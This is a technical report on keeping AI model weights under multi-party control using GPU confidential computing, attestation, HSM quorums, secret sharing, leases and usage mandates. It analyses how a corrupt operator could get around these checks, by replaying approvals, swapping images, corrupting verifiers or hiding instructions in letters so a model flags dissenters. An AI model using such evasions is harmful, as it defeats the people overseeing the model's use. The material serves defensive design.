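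Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected group from eight GPUs to a whole rack. Its NVL72 system has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes a company briefing in which NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. The 400 GB model doesn't need that much hardware, but a model too large for eight GPUs could run on the rack without sending readable data between servers. These are NVIDIA's claims about its own product, and Rubin's design is too new to have had outside study like Gu and colleagues' work on the H100.

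| Hardware and mode | GPUs protected together | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | Encrypted | Blocked |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Readable |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |

### Using a GPU without a confidential mode

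Many accelerators have no confidential mode. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer Anthropic, compares two ways to include an accelerator in a protected system.

The accelerator can have its own protection, as NVIDIA's do. In the simplest design, only the accelerator can obtain the key, so the CPU passes along encrypted data that it can't read, and the server needs no confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's design needs protection on both chips because the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU. An operator can therefore attack either chip, and the CPU holds the data key.

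The alternative is to connect an ordinary accelerator to a protected environment on the CPU, and use the CPU or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) to block all other software on the server from reaching the accelerator. But the weights cross to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the approach "is not airtight". They say it would also need memory encryption on the accelerator and a way to turn off the accelerator's debugging features. A company worried about a hacked program on its own server might accept this approach, but it doesn't protect against the operator in the example, who can open the case and attach a probe.

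The paper's scope excludes the connections between accelerators, so it doesn't settle how to protect a model that needs eight accelerators.

### How a GPU proves that it is genuine

Before anyone sends the data key, they need evidence that the server contains a real NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode and isn't running a program that imitates one. NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU at the factory, and the key never leaves the chip. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with fingerprints of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign its attestation reports.

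According to Gu and colleagues, the program that checks a report follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a tampered driver could otherwise supply a false one. It also contacts an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

The report contains 64 records with fingerprints of the GPU's firmware and settings. The checking program compares these with the values expected for that version of the firmware and driver, which it downloads from NVIDIA in a signed file. If any fingerprint doesn't match, the GPU fails the check. A GPU would fail if an operator had turned confidential mode off or put it into developer mode.

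The GPU's driver also blocks all work until software in the virtual machine sets a "ready" flag, normally after attestation. This helps prevent mistakes, but according to NVIDIA's 2025 notes a user can set the flag by hand, and developer mode sets it automatically. The data key therefore has to stay outside the virtual machine until attestation has succeeded.

### From a report to a key

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how the key gets to the server. It belongs to a reference design, which NVIDIA last updated in June 2026, for AI companies that want to run their models on customers' machines without letting customers copy them. The sequence is:

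1. The company that owns the model builds and signs the software image, encrypts the weights, and stores the key in a key-management system together with a policy for releasing it.
2. The operator configures the server, turns on confidential mode and starts the approved image in a confidential virtual machine.
3. A verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that the verifier has not used before. Software inside collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU, along with measurements of the image, all tied to that nonce.
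4. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and its policy. It rejects unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and old evidence.
5. The key broker confirms who is requesting the key and that the verifier accepted the evidence, then sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
6. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

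The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old report. Suppose the operator starts the approved image on Monday and saves the report. On Tuesday they start an altered version that would write the weights to disk, and send Monday's report. NVIDIA's and the CPU maker's signatures on it are still valid, and every fingerprint matches. But the report contains Monday's nonce, and the verifier sent a different one on Tuesday. The operator can't replace the nonce without invalidating the signatures, and can't prepare a report in advance because they don't know which nonce the verifier will choose.

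Even with the nonce, the operator could forward Tuesday's number to a second server that runs the approved image, then present that server's fresh report as the altered server's. The NIST prototype blocks this by having the software create a new key pair, a step that Pattern Labs and Anthropic also include in their design. The broker encrypts the data key with the public key in the report. Only the second server holds the matching private key, so the altered server can't decrypt the data key.

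The shared nonce also shows that the CPU's and the GPU's evidence are both recent, but it doesn't by itself show that the two chips are in the same machine. For that, the verifier has to rely on the measured software to collect the report from the GPU it is connected to. An operator who had broken the CPU's protection might be able to substitute a report from a genuine GPU in another machine.

### Who decides which software is approved

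The signatures show that certain software is running, but people still have to decide whether that software is acceptable. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a container design in which a separate service supplies the list of known good measurements. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with this list and may send parts of the evidence to NVIDIA or Intel for checking. If the operator could add an altered image's measurement to the list, that image would pass every check.

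The location of the key-management system matters for the same reason. NVIDIA's sequence stores the keys in an on-premises system, presumably the customer's. The design gives the model's owner control of the keys, so the customer must not have administrator rights over that system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this can go wrong with a cloud provider's key service. An attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key's policy to grant themselves access, and decrypt the weights, all without touching a protected chip. Running the key service on the owner's machine avoids this problem, but the owner then has to build a secure service that checks attestation correctly, which is difficult.

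The approvers also have to know what software a fingerprint stands for, because they can't tell from a short string of characters whether that software saves a copy of the weights. Reading the source code helps only if the software image was built from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever builds the image could add something to it, and that an attacker could tamper with the build tools.

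The best remedy they suggest is a reproducible build, which gives the same result for everyone who runs it. In the example, the company could publish its source code, and the court, the committee, the audit office and the ministry could each have their own technicians build the image. If all five fingerprints match, no single party has secretly added anything. Every step has to be reproducible, including compiling the program and packaging it as an image, which takes some work. If a reproducible build isn't possible, specialists can compare the finished program with the source code, or the approvers can rely on an image that outsiders have already examined.

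Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the image a general loader that contains no secrets, can run many different models and rarely needs changing. Approvers would then not have to review it often, but its fingerprint doesn't identify the model. If the same loader runs a harmless model and a dangerous one, each model needs its own data key, and the approvers have to know which key they are releasing.

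### Sealing the key to one machine

Sealing happens entirely on the server, whereas key release requires a decision by an outside service. The processor derives an encryption key from a secret in the chip and the measurement of the running software. The software can encrypt data with this key before it shuts down. The processor will produce the same key again only for the same software on the same chip, so a different program, or the same program on another machine, can't decrypt the data.

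Sealing the data key to the server's disk is convenient for a server that restarts often, because it doesn't need to contact anyone, but it would be a serious mistake under a quorum rule. If three approvers agree to a single start and the approved software seals the key, the operator can then restart the model at any time without a new approval, even if all five approvers now object. Attestation wouldn't reveal a problem, because the software is exactly what they approved. The reviewers therefore need to check that the image never seals the data key or stores it in any other way.

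Sealing can also lock out the owner. If the chip fails, nobody can open the sealed file, and a software update changes the measurement, so the new version can't open it either. The owner would have to keep another copy of the key anyway.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the related option of running the key service inside the server's protected environment, so that the key is created there and never leaves. They write that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is hard to build with some current virtual machines because they cannot store a secret permanently. A service that ran continuously could keep the key in encrypted memory, but it would lose the key if the server stopped.

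Keeping the key where no person can get it makes sense for RAND's goal of preventing theft. But if a quorum must approve, part of the process has to stay outside the server, where the approvers can still refuse. An HSM can do this by holding the wrapping key, but then the data key has to be sent across a network each time the model starts.

### No person in the sequence

In NVIDIA's published sequence, a person makes decisions only at the beginning, when the model's owner writes the policy. The rest is automatic, as in the NIST prototype. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so it isn't repeated for each question a user asks the model.

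NVIDIA's customers need the weights to unlock automatically once the software and GPU pass the check. An AI company that sends its model to a bank wants to be sure that the bank can't copy the weights, but it has already sold the bank the right to use them. If the bank's server restarts during the night, the company doesn't want its directors to have to approve the restart.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected by default and connecting it, automatically or by hand, only when the weights need decrypting. If someone has to connect it by hand, the operator can't start the model whenever they like. But whoever has access to the connection can then decide alone, which is a 1-of-1 rule, and while connected, the service would still release the key to any approved machine that requested it.

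In the example, the operator could restart the approved image fifty times in one night. Each time, the CPU and the GPUs would produce valid evidence with a fresh nonce, and the broker would release the data key without notifying any of the five approvers.

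## How could collected approvals become a condition of decrypting the weights?

A key broker checks the machine but not whether the approvers agree. An HSM that requires a quorum to use a key counts the approvers' signatures, but it can't verify whether the data key is going to a protected server or to the operator's laptop. To enforce both conditions, the approvals and the attestation have to apply to the same release of the same key.

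There are at least three ways to do this on the example server. In design A, an HSM counts the approvals and then re-encrypts the data key so that only the attested server can decrypt it. In design B, each of the five approvers holds a share of the data key, and three of them send their shares to the attested server, which rebuilds the key. In design C, the broker releases the data key after attestation, as it does today, and the approved software won't load the model until it has checked three signatures.

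### Design A: an HSM counts the approvals

The five institutions set up the HSM together. They create the wrapping key inside it, register one public key for each approver, and require three approvals to use the wrapping key and four to change that rule. The company encrypts the weights with the data key, and the HSM wraps the data key. The encrypted weights and the wrapped data key go onto the server's disk.

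Each start of the model takes nine steps:

1. The operator starts the approved image in a confidential virtual machine, with the eight GPUs in confidential mode.
2. The software in the virtual machine asks a verifier for a nonce and generates a new key pair. The private key stays in protected memory.
3. The software collects signed reports from the CPU and the GPUs, all containing the nonce. The CPU's report also contains a fingerprint of the new public key.
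4. The verifier checks the reports and signs a short statement that this public key belongs to a server with eight genuine B200s, running an image with this measurement.
5. The operator gets a second nonce from the HSM and fills in a release request. It identifies the model by its wrapped data key and a hash (fingerprint) of its weights, and it also contains the image's measurement, the server's public key, the purpose, an expiry time and the HSM's nonce. The operator sends the request and the verifier's statement to all five approvers.
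6. Each approver's own device checks the verifier's signature and displays the request. An approver who agrees signs the whole request.
7. Once three approvers have signed, the operator sends the request, the signatures and the wrapped data key to the HSM.
8. The HSM checks the signatures, the expiry time and its nonce. It unwraps the data key internally, encrypts the data key and the request together with the server's public key, and returns the result.
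9. The operator passes the result to the virtual machine. The software opens it with the private key, decrypts the weights, checks that their hash matches the request, and loads 50 GB onto each GPU.

The operator handles nearly every message and can read them all except the HSM's reply, which is the only one containing the data key. If the operator loses or delays messages, the model stays switched off.

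Step 8 is the hardest to buy off the shelf. HSMs normally unwrap a key and rewrap it in separate commands. Between them, the data key sits in the HSM as an ordinary key, and anyone with the right permissions could wrap it for a different public key. One solution is to run the customer's own code inside the HSM to combine both commands into one operation. Fortanix's plugins might do this, provided the plugin's code explicitly requests the quorum's approval.

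With AWS's newer command-line tool, wrapping a key can require a quorum, so another option may be to keep the data key itself in the HSM and require three approvals each time anyone wraps it for a server. The approvers would still need to confirm that the token they sign is valid for only one particular public key.

### What each approval has to cover

The server's public key is the most important item in the request. If the approvers' signatures didn't cover it, the operator could collect three honest approvals, replace the public key with one made on a laptop, and send the altered request to the HSM. The HSM would encrypt the data key for the laptop, and the operator could then decrypt the weights at any time without another approval.

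The measurement identifies the program that holds the matching private key. A verifier may accept several versions of that program, such as the current one, last month's and a test version that writes debugging information to disk. If the approvers signed only the public key, the operator could start the test version, pass attestation and look for the weights in the debugging files.

The wrapped data key identifies the model. If the request left out this key and the approved image were a general loader, the operator could collect approvals for an invoice-sorting model and then send the HSM the wrapped key of a much more dangerous model.

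The approval has to include the hash as well as name the key, because the company may have encrypted several versions of a model with the same key, and the operator could otherwise swap in an older one. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, Sharif defines a signature over a hash of a model's weights that could serve here. The draft has a separate signed record for quantization, which means rounding the weights to save memory. Rounding changes the hash, so the approvers would have to approve a rounded copy separately. The HSM can't check the hash because it never receives the 400 GB of weights, so the software in the virtual machine checks it in step 9.

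The HSM cannot check that the model will be used for its stated purpose. It can only confirm that the approvers signed a request containing the words "sorting invoices". Including the purpose is still useful because everyone who signs agrees to the same statement, and the other approvers can hold the operator to it. Otherwise, the operator could tell the court that the model would sort invoices and tell the audit office that it would translate letters.

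If approval requests didn't expire, an operator could start the server in January, collect three signatures for a harmless project, and leave the weights encrypted. In June, after a change of government, the operator could send those signatures to the HSM even if none of the three approvers would sign again. The server would have to keep running to retain its private key, but that would only use electricity and leave GPUs idle. The HSM should use its own clock to check whether a request has expired. Securosys' *Glossary* describes time limits measured from a timestamp that the HSM supplies, so changing the server's clock doesn't extend them.

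The verifier's nonce stops the operator from combining a new CPU report with an old report from a GPU that they have since switched out of confidential mode.

The HSM's nonce makes each set of approvals valid for a single release, but in design A the main protection against replay is the virtual machine's new key pair. Suppose the operator sends Monday's request to the HSM again on Tuesday. Without a nonce, the HSM would encrypt the data key for Monday's public key again, but the matching private key disappeared when Monday's virtual machine shut down. The operator could also have saved the HSM's reply on Monday, which no nonce would prevent, but that reply is useless without the same private key. The people who review the image must therefore check that it never stores the private key. The nonce mostly keeps the log accurate, so that an auditor can match every release to three signatures.

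Each approver also has to sign all the items together. If they signed the purpose and the public key separately, the operator could combine a harmless purpose from one request with a public key from another.

### Who checks the GPU's evidence?

In design A, the HSM checks the approvers' signatures but not the GPU's report. Checking the report requires up-to-date reference values and a connection to NVIDIA's revocation service, but HSM firmware rarely changes, and owners often keep the device off the internet. A separate verifier therefore checks the report, and both the HSM and the approvers rely on its result.

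An operator who corrupts whoever runs that verifier can get a signed statement that a laptop is a server with eight genuine B200s. If three approvers then authorize a routine job, such as sorting invoices, the HSM encrypts the data key for the laptop, and the operator has the weights permanently. No one else has to be dishonest, and the log would show three valid signatures.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its reference design, makes a single "key-release authority" responsible for the expected measurements, the supporting certificates and the audit of releases. That works for an AI company protecting its own model, because the company can be the authority. Among five institutions that don't trust one another, whichever one became the authority would set the standard for releasing the key, apply it and keep the record of its own releases.

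Commercial services differ in who does this job. The AI company Cohere uses Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, for its encrypted model service, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. The cloud company CoreWeave has announced its own attestation services, and a customer's key-management system can require their results before it releases a key. CoreWeave says the wider framework minimises its role in what customers have to trust. But if CoreWeave were the operator in the example, approvers who used its service would be relying on the operator to check its own machine.

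One remedy is to require the verifier's signature in the quorum. Securosys allows groups to be joined by AND, so the rule could require signatures from the verifier and three of the five approvers on the same release request. An operator could then no longer skip verification or persuade a hurried approver to sign without looking at the verifier's statement.

A corrupt verifier would still sign, so the second group should contain several verifiers run by different organisations. If the audit office, a university and a foreign regulator each ran one, and the HSM required two of the three, the operator would have to corrupt two organisations, and one verifier could be offline without stopping the model. Requiring only one of the three would be worse than having a single verifier, because corrupting any of them would be enough. All three would still rely on NVIDIA for the expected values and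 the root certificate, so a mistake or a stolen key at NVIDIA could lead all three to sign when they shouldn't.

If the operator has to send the approvers the reports from the CPU and the GPUs, each institution can also run its own verification program before signing. The operator would then have to fool three approvers separately, or one if two were already corrupt. Each institution would need technical staff to keep its verifier up to date, which may be difficult for a parliamentary committee.

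The verifier could also run inside a TEE. The approvers could then use attestation to confirm that it is running published code that its administrator hasn't changed. The verifier needs no GPU, so its attestation evidence is much simpler to check. The list of acceptable measurements must also be part of what the TEE measures. Otherwise the administrator could add an altered image's measurement to the list without changing the code.

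Polygon, a blockchain company, says that independent organisations run the policies of the key service behind its customers' digital wallets, so Polygon can't change the policies alone. This is the company's description of its own product, but the arrangement would suit a key broker shared by five institutions.

### Design B: each approver holds part of the key

Design B has no central HSM. The owner splits the data key using Shamir's secret sharing, gives one share to each approver, and destroys the original. When the operator starts the server, the software generates a key pair and sends its attestation and the release request to all five approvers. Each approver checks the attestation independently. Those who agree use the server's public key to encrypt their share together with the signed request, then send it back. When the software has three shares that came with the same request, it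 rebuilds the data key in protected memory.

Because the five approvers check the server separately, an attacker has no single verifier to target. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a smaller version, in which the company that owns the model and the person using it each verify the same protected environment. Only the company's check controls the key there, whereas in design B each of the five approvers holds part of it. The disadvantage of separate checks is that an institution that hasn't updated its verifier after a firmware change will refuse a good server.

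A corrupt approver can also send a false share. In the earlier example, with the secret 11, approvers 1, 2 and 3 had the shares 4, 3 and 8. If approver 3 sends 9 instead of 8, the software calculates 3 × 4 − 3 × 3 + 9 = 12, which is the wrong key. With standard encryption methods, the software can detect that the key is wrong, but it can't tell which approver lied. If all five had sent shares, it could try each of the ten possible groups of three to look for the right key. Some versions of secret sharing publish extra values that let anyone check each share on its own.

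The main weakness is that a share can be reused. A signature in design A approves one request, but a share helps decrypt the model whenever two others are available. A share that is stolen, or kept by an approver who leaves, therefore remains a risk. Even if the owner re-encrypts the weights with a new data key, the old share still helps decrypt any copy of the old file that the operator has kept.

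Threshold cryptography reduces this problem. The approvers keep their shares of the wrapping key and send the server only partial decryptions of one wrapped data key, so a badly written image could leak that model's data key but couldn't collect the shares that protect the next model.

Financial firms that hold digital assets already work in a similar way. In a design that Ethereum IPTF describes, several computers each hold a share of a signing key, and none ever has the whole key. A policy program checks each transaction against spending limits and required approvals before the computers sign it jointly. This is easier than design B in one respect, because a signature is safe to publish, while design B depends on the server's TEE to hide the rebuilt data key.

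### Design C: the approved software counts the signatures

Design C needs very little change to NVIDIA's published sequence. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the company that owns the model supplies a hardened software image. Design C adds a few pages of code to that image so that it decrypts the weights only after receiving three valid signatures on a release request.

This works with any key broker, even one without quorum features, and the code can apply rules that no HSM supports. The same code could keep checking approvals after the model has loaded. The software could also check a single signature from a key that an HSM uses only when three approvers agree. AWS's newer tool would be suitable for this because it can require a quorum for signing, though not for decrypting.

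The measured image must contain the approvers' public keys. If it read them from an ordinary settings file, the operator could replace them with five keys of their own and sign every approval themselves. Replacing an approver therefore changes the image's measurement, so somebody has to add the new measurement to the broker's list and remove the old one.

Replay is much more dangerous here than in design A. The software keeps no record of earlier starts, so it can't detect reused signatures. An operator who saved Monday's three approvals could use them again on any later day. An expiry time doesn't reliably prevent this, because a virtual machine often takes the date from its host computer, which the operator controls. The software has to create a new nonce at each start and accept only signatures that cover it.

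The broker is a bigger problem because it releases the data key to any image on its list, and the approvers don't control that list. An administrator of the broker could add an image that lacks the signature check and get the weights without any approvals. If the administrator can also read the stored key, they don't even need to change the list. The five institutions could require their own quorum for every change to the list, but someone would still have to make sure that no one can access the key directly.

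Design C also sends the data key, without any proof that the approvers have agreed, to a server that the operator controls. An operator who could read the TEE's memory could therefore get the key without any approvals, while in designs A and B they would first need an approved start.

### Testing the designs against five attacks

| Attack | Design A: HSM counts | Design B: approvers hold shares | Design C: software counts |
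|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt host administrator | Gets only ciphertext; can block a start | Gets only ciphertext; can block a start | Gets only ciphertext, if the image contains the approvers' public keys |
| Corrupt key-broker administrator | Can delay requests; can expose the data key if they also run the only verifier | There is no central broker; a hacked approver exposes one share | Gets the data key without any approvals |
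| Two corrupt approvers | One signature short | One share short, but can send false shares | One signature short |
| Replayed approval | Fails, because the old private key no longer exists | Fails for the same reason | Succeeds unless the software creates a new nonce at each start |
| Swapped image | The verifier rejects it, unless the only verifier is corrupt | Each approver rejects it separately | The broker rejects it, unless someone has added it to the list |

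An operator can combine these attacks. Suppose two approvers are corrupt and the operator has also hacked a third approver's computer. In design B, the operator has three shares and can rebuild the data key on a laptop. In design C, the operator can start the model, but only inside the approved image. In design A, if the HSM requires only the approvers' signatures, three of them are enough to send the data key to a laptop. If it also requires signatures from two of three independent verifiers, the operator has to corrupt two more organisations.

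For the example, design A with a separate group of verifiers looks strongest. It also lets the institutions replace an approver without re-encrypting the weights, and it leaves a log that all five can inspect. But design A puts the wrapping key in one device, so all five institutions have to trust its manufacturer and the people who set it up. Design B avoids this, and it may be the only design the institutions can agree on if they come from rival countries that wouldn't accept each other's HSMs. Design C is the easiest to build, and it could be reasonable where someone the operator can't influence controls the broker.

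### What exists so far

The parts exist, but none of the products and demonstrations below combines a three-of-five rule with attestation of a GPU.

The published protocol closest to design A is the Weight Custody Manifest, released in September 2026 by OPAQUE, a company that runs AI software in protected hardware. This open standard controls where a model's weights can be decrypted after they leave the developer's servers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes how it works. The protected software asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The CPU's attestation, and the GPU's where required, ties the challenge to the software's measurement and to a temporary key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the decryption key so that only that software can read it. The model's developer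 sets the conditions and can withdraw access later.

These steps closely match design A's, except that no people approve the release. The article describes one developer who signs the conditions and one broker that applies them, and it mentions no quorum rule. Adding one would mean making the broker require three signatures covering the same challenge and the same temporary key. The broker's administrator would remain a single point of failure unless an HSM counted the signatures.

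The evidence that the standard works is also limited. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. But according to Help Net Security, the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. OPAQUE acknowledges that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip.

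Fortanix sells parts that might make up design A. Its key-management product can require a quorum for cryptographic operations, and a companion product checks the CPU and GPU before a key is released. *How Can Enterprises Deploy Proprietary AI Models On-Premises Without Exposing Enterprise Data* (Jaiswal, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes the release as automatic, "with no human in the loop", and presents this as a strength because the customer's staff can't override the check. The post doesn't discuss combining the check with the quorum, so a buyer would have to ask whether the two products can do this.

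The cloud company Corvex (2026) announced a similar service in March, in which the model's owner holds the keys and releases them after attestation. Its press release doesn't mention a quorum. The release also states that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory in hardware, which conflicts with Gu and colleagues' finding that firewalls protect an H100's memory and the weights inside are unencrypted. The difference matters to a buyer worried about someone opening the chip's package.

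A US patent issued in May 2026 comes closer to design B. Rademacher, Gharibi and colleagues (2026), in *System and method for privately hosting machine learning models and collaborative computations*, point out that a TEE protects a virtual machine from the owner of the computer but can't protect two co-owners of the virtual machine from each other. Their system stores the model on an encrypted disk and splits control of the disk's master key between two parties. A service provider starts a virtual machine from an image with remote login and other networking software removed. An attestation report then shows that taking part in decryption is safe. The two parties unlock the key through secure multiparty computation, in which each contributes a secret input without learning the other's.

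This is a 2-of-2 rule, so one dishonest party can't open the model alone, but the model stays closed if either party is absent. Extending the rule to three of five would require a different way of splitting the key. A patent doesn't establish that anybody has built the invention it describes and claims.

The best public demonstration of a model that needs someone else's continuing consent to run is from 2023, when the French startup Mithril Security built one with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a "custodian" who owns a model and a "borrower" who runs it without being trusted with the weights. The borrower starts an enclave, a protected region on an Intel processor, with no model inside. The enclave proves to the custodian's server what software it is running, and the custodian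 then sends the model over an encrypted connection. Before each use, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the borrower has requests left. If the custodian switches the server off, the model stops answering.

The custodian is a single party, so this is a 1-of-1 rule, though three approvers could take over its decisions. Sending a 400 GB model at every start would also be impractical, which is one reason to send a 32-byte key instead. The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a specialised medical model far smaller than a modern language model, on an ordinary processor. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) acknowledges that the system was not necessarily ready to deploy, because of its speed and because some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures.

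Some AI companies already require a second person to approve access to weights. According to Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections, the security standard for its more capable models, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 still lists the second approval, which also applies to other sensitive resources, but the company redacted part of the description for safety reasons.

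Anthropic requires several people's approval before an employee can access the weights, but its models answer users without anyone's approval. The published descriptions mention a system that automates the requirement, but not an HSM that counts approvals or an attestation check that enforces them. If ordinary software enforces the rule, that software's administrators could presumably change it.

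The February report also excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the ASL-3 protections must withstand. Anthropic defines them as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The operator in the example fits this definition almost exactly.

Anthropic also studied hardware protection in a 2025 paper with Pattern Labs. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system for running language models in TEEs, notes that the paper gave a high-level overview but no deployable implementation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in 2026, the company recommends that AI developers protect their models against insiders up to and including the chief executive. That goes further than Anthropic's own current controls. A rule that two employees enforce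 on each other would be weak protection against a chief executive who can dismiss them both.

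## Can approval be required for each use, and not only when the model is loaded?

In designs A, B and C, three signatures cover everything the model does until its next start. If the example server handles one request per second for 30 days, those signatures cover about 2.6 million requests.

The approvers also can't withdraw their consent. Suppose that on the fourth day the court learns that the operator is using the model to draft arrest lists, and all five approvers want to stop it. Deleting the wrapping key from the HSM would have no effect, because the server no longer needs it. They could send the server a signed order to shut down, but the operator controls the server's network connection and can discard the order. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding governance features to AI chips. It concludes that, because a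 device's owner controls what information reaches it, the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless someone renews it.

Such a permission could cover holding the weights, answering particular kinds of request, or using the chip at all.

### Restarting without asking

An expiring permission does little if the operator can restart the model without a new one. If the image sealed the data key to the server's disk, the operator could restart a one-day run two days later, and the HSM's log would still show a single run.

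The remedy is an image that cannot keep a secret after the virtual machine stops. It should start from a read-only disk whose fingerprint is part of the measurement, and keep its temporary files in protected memory, which is lost at shutdown. It should contain no code that requests a sealing key from the processor. The builders also need to turn off swap files and crash dumps, which copy memory to disk, possibly without encryption.

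Some platforms can save a running confidential virtual machine or move it to another computer, and a saved copy could contain the data key. Attestation reports from Intel and AMD processors show whether a virtual machine allows such a move, so the verifier can refuse any virtual machine that does.

The builders also have to decide what happens when the inference program crashes but the virtual machine keeps running. If the image erased the data key after loading the weights, it would need three new approvals to load them again. If it kept the key, it could recover in seconds, but the key would stay in the CPU's memory for longer. Keeping the key seems reasonable until the approved period ends, since the approvers have already agreed to let the model run during that time.

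### Leases

A lease is an approval with an end date. In design A, the release request would state a duration, such as one day. When that time runs out, the approved software would erase the model unless three approvers had signed a renewal. It would have to erase the weights as well as the data key, because erasing only the 32-byte key would leave 400 GB of readable weights on the GPUs, and the model would keep running.

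If the approvers change their minds, the operator can still use the model until the lease expires. With a one-week lease, an operator who starts misusing the model on the first day can continue for six more days.

Reloading the weights takes little time. If each GPU can receive encrypted data at about 10 GB per second, all eight can load their 50 GB shares at once in 5 seconds. If all 400 GB had to pass through one GPU's connection, loading would take 40 seconds. Even with a new lease every hour, reloading would take only 0.14% to 1.1% of the time. Reading the file from disk could be slower, but the operator can keep the encrypted file in the server's ordinary memory.

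People are much slower. Hourly leases would need 72 signatures a day, some in the middle of the night. If each check took five minutes, an approver who handled every renewal would spend two hours a day on checks, and would probably soon stop reading requests that all looked the same. Daily leases need 90 signatures in a 30-day month, and weekly leases about 13. The approvers can sign ahead of time, so a slow reply doesn't have to interrupt the service.

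The software could also renew a lease by checking the new signatures and keeping the weights in place. That would save a few seconds, but a full restart brings back the approved software and removes whatever a hacker left in memory. The measurement covers only the software that loaded at launch, so it doesn't reveal a hacker who broke into the virtual machine afterwards.

A lease also needs a clock that the operator can't change, so it can't rely on the date that the host supplies. Intel's and AMD's recent processors give confidential virtual machines a time counter that the host isn't supposed to be able to alter. The software should start counting when it creates its key pair, before it asks for approval. If it started when the HSM's reply arrived, the operator could delay the start of the lease by holding back the reply.

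A lease could instead limit how much the model computes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists quantities that a chip could meter, including energy, arithmetic operations, data moved to memory and clock cycles. It cites an argument for metering clock cycles because they are relatively easy to track and harder to tamper with. But if a lease limited only computation, an operator could save the allowance and use it when the approvers would no longer agree. A lease should therefore limit both time and computation.

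### Mandates that the software checks

Even a one-day lease lets the operator ask the model anything for a day. To control what the model does, the approvers could sign a mandate stating who may use the model, for what, how much and until when. The approved software would check every request against this mandate.

The closest published match is a licence in *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), a mathematical proposal for letting the people affected by an AI agent decide together whether it may run. The licence specifies a model, a computing budget, a time window and a policy.

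For the invoice-sorting model, the three approvers might each sign once for a mandate that lets finance ministry staff submit up to 200,000 invoices during November. The mandate would contain the exact instruction given to the model and allow only one of forty category codes as an answer. When the mandate arrives, the software checks its three signatures. For each invoice, it then checks the sender's credentials and the date, adds one to a counter, places the invoice text after the fixed instruction, and rejects any answer that isn't one of the forty codes.

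The software can't check the purpose. Petrie and colleagues point out that hardware can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only where the computations differ technically. In their example, a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Chandra and colleagues similarly distinguish facts from meaning. Attestation can show that a certain model used a certain amount of computing power in a sandbox, but someone outside the hardware has to judge whether the result did any harm.

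The approvers therefore have to translate the purpose into conditions that a program can test. This works fairly well in the invoice example, because a model that can only output one of forty category codes can't write an arrest list. Still, the operator could submit private letters instead of invoices, each with an added sentence telling the model to answer with code 7 if the writer opposes the government. If this worked, the operator could screen 200,000 letters for dissent in a month. The approvers could make this harder by requiring each document to carry a valid number from the ministry's accounting system. The image could also encrypt a copy of each request for the audit office, which could read a random sample.

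A mandate for a general assistant would be much weaker. Staff who use a model to write letters, summarise reports and answer questions need to send and receive free text, so the approvers can limit little more than who uses it and how much. The software could run a second model to classify requests, but a classifier makes mistakes, and an operator could try different wordings until one got through.

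The limit on volume is easier to enforce, but it depends on a counter in protected memory, which resets when the server restarts. If the mandate were still valid after a restart, the operator could run 400,000 requests instead of 200,000. The operator could also send the same mandate to ten servers and run two million. O'Gara and colleagues describe both attacks against licences for chips. They suggest numbering the licences so that a chip rejects old ones, and naming the chip in each licence. Numbering requires secure memory that survives a power cut, which the image in the example deliberately doesn't use. Instead, the mandate can include the server's public key, which ties it to one server and one start, as the key does in a release request. The approvers have to sign for each start anyway, so they can sign the new mandate at the same time.

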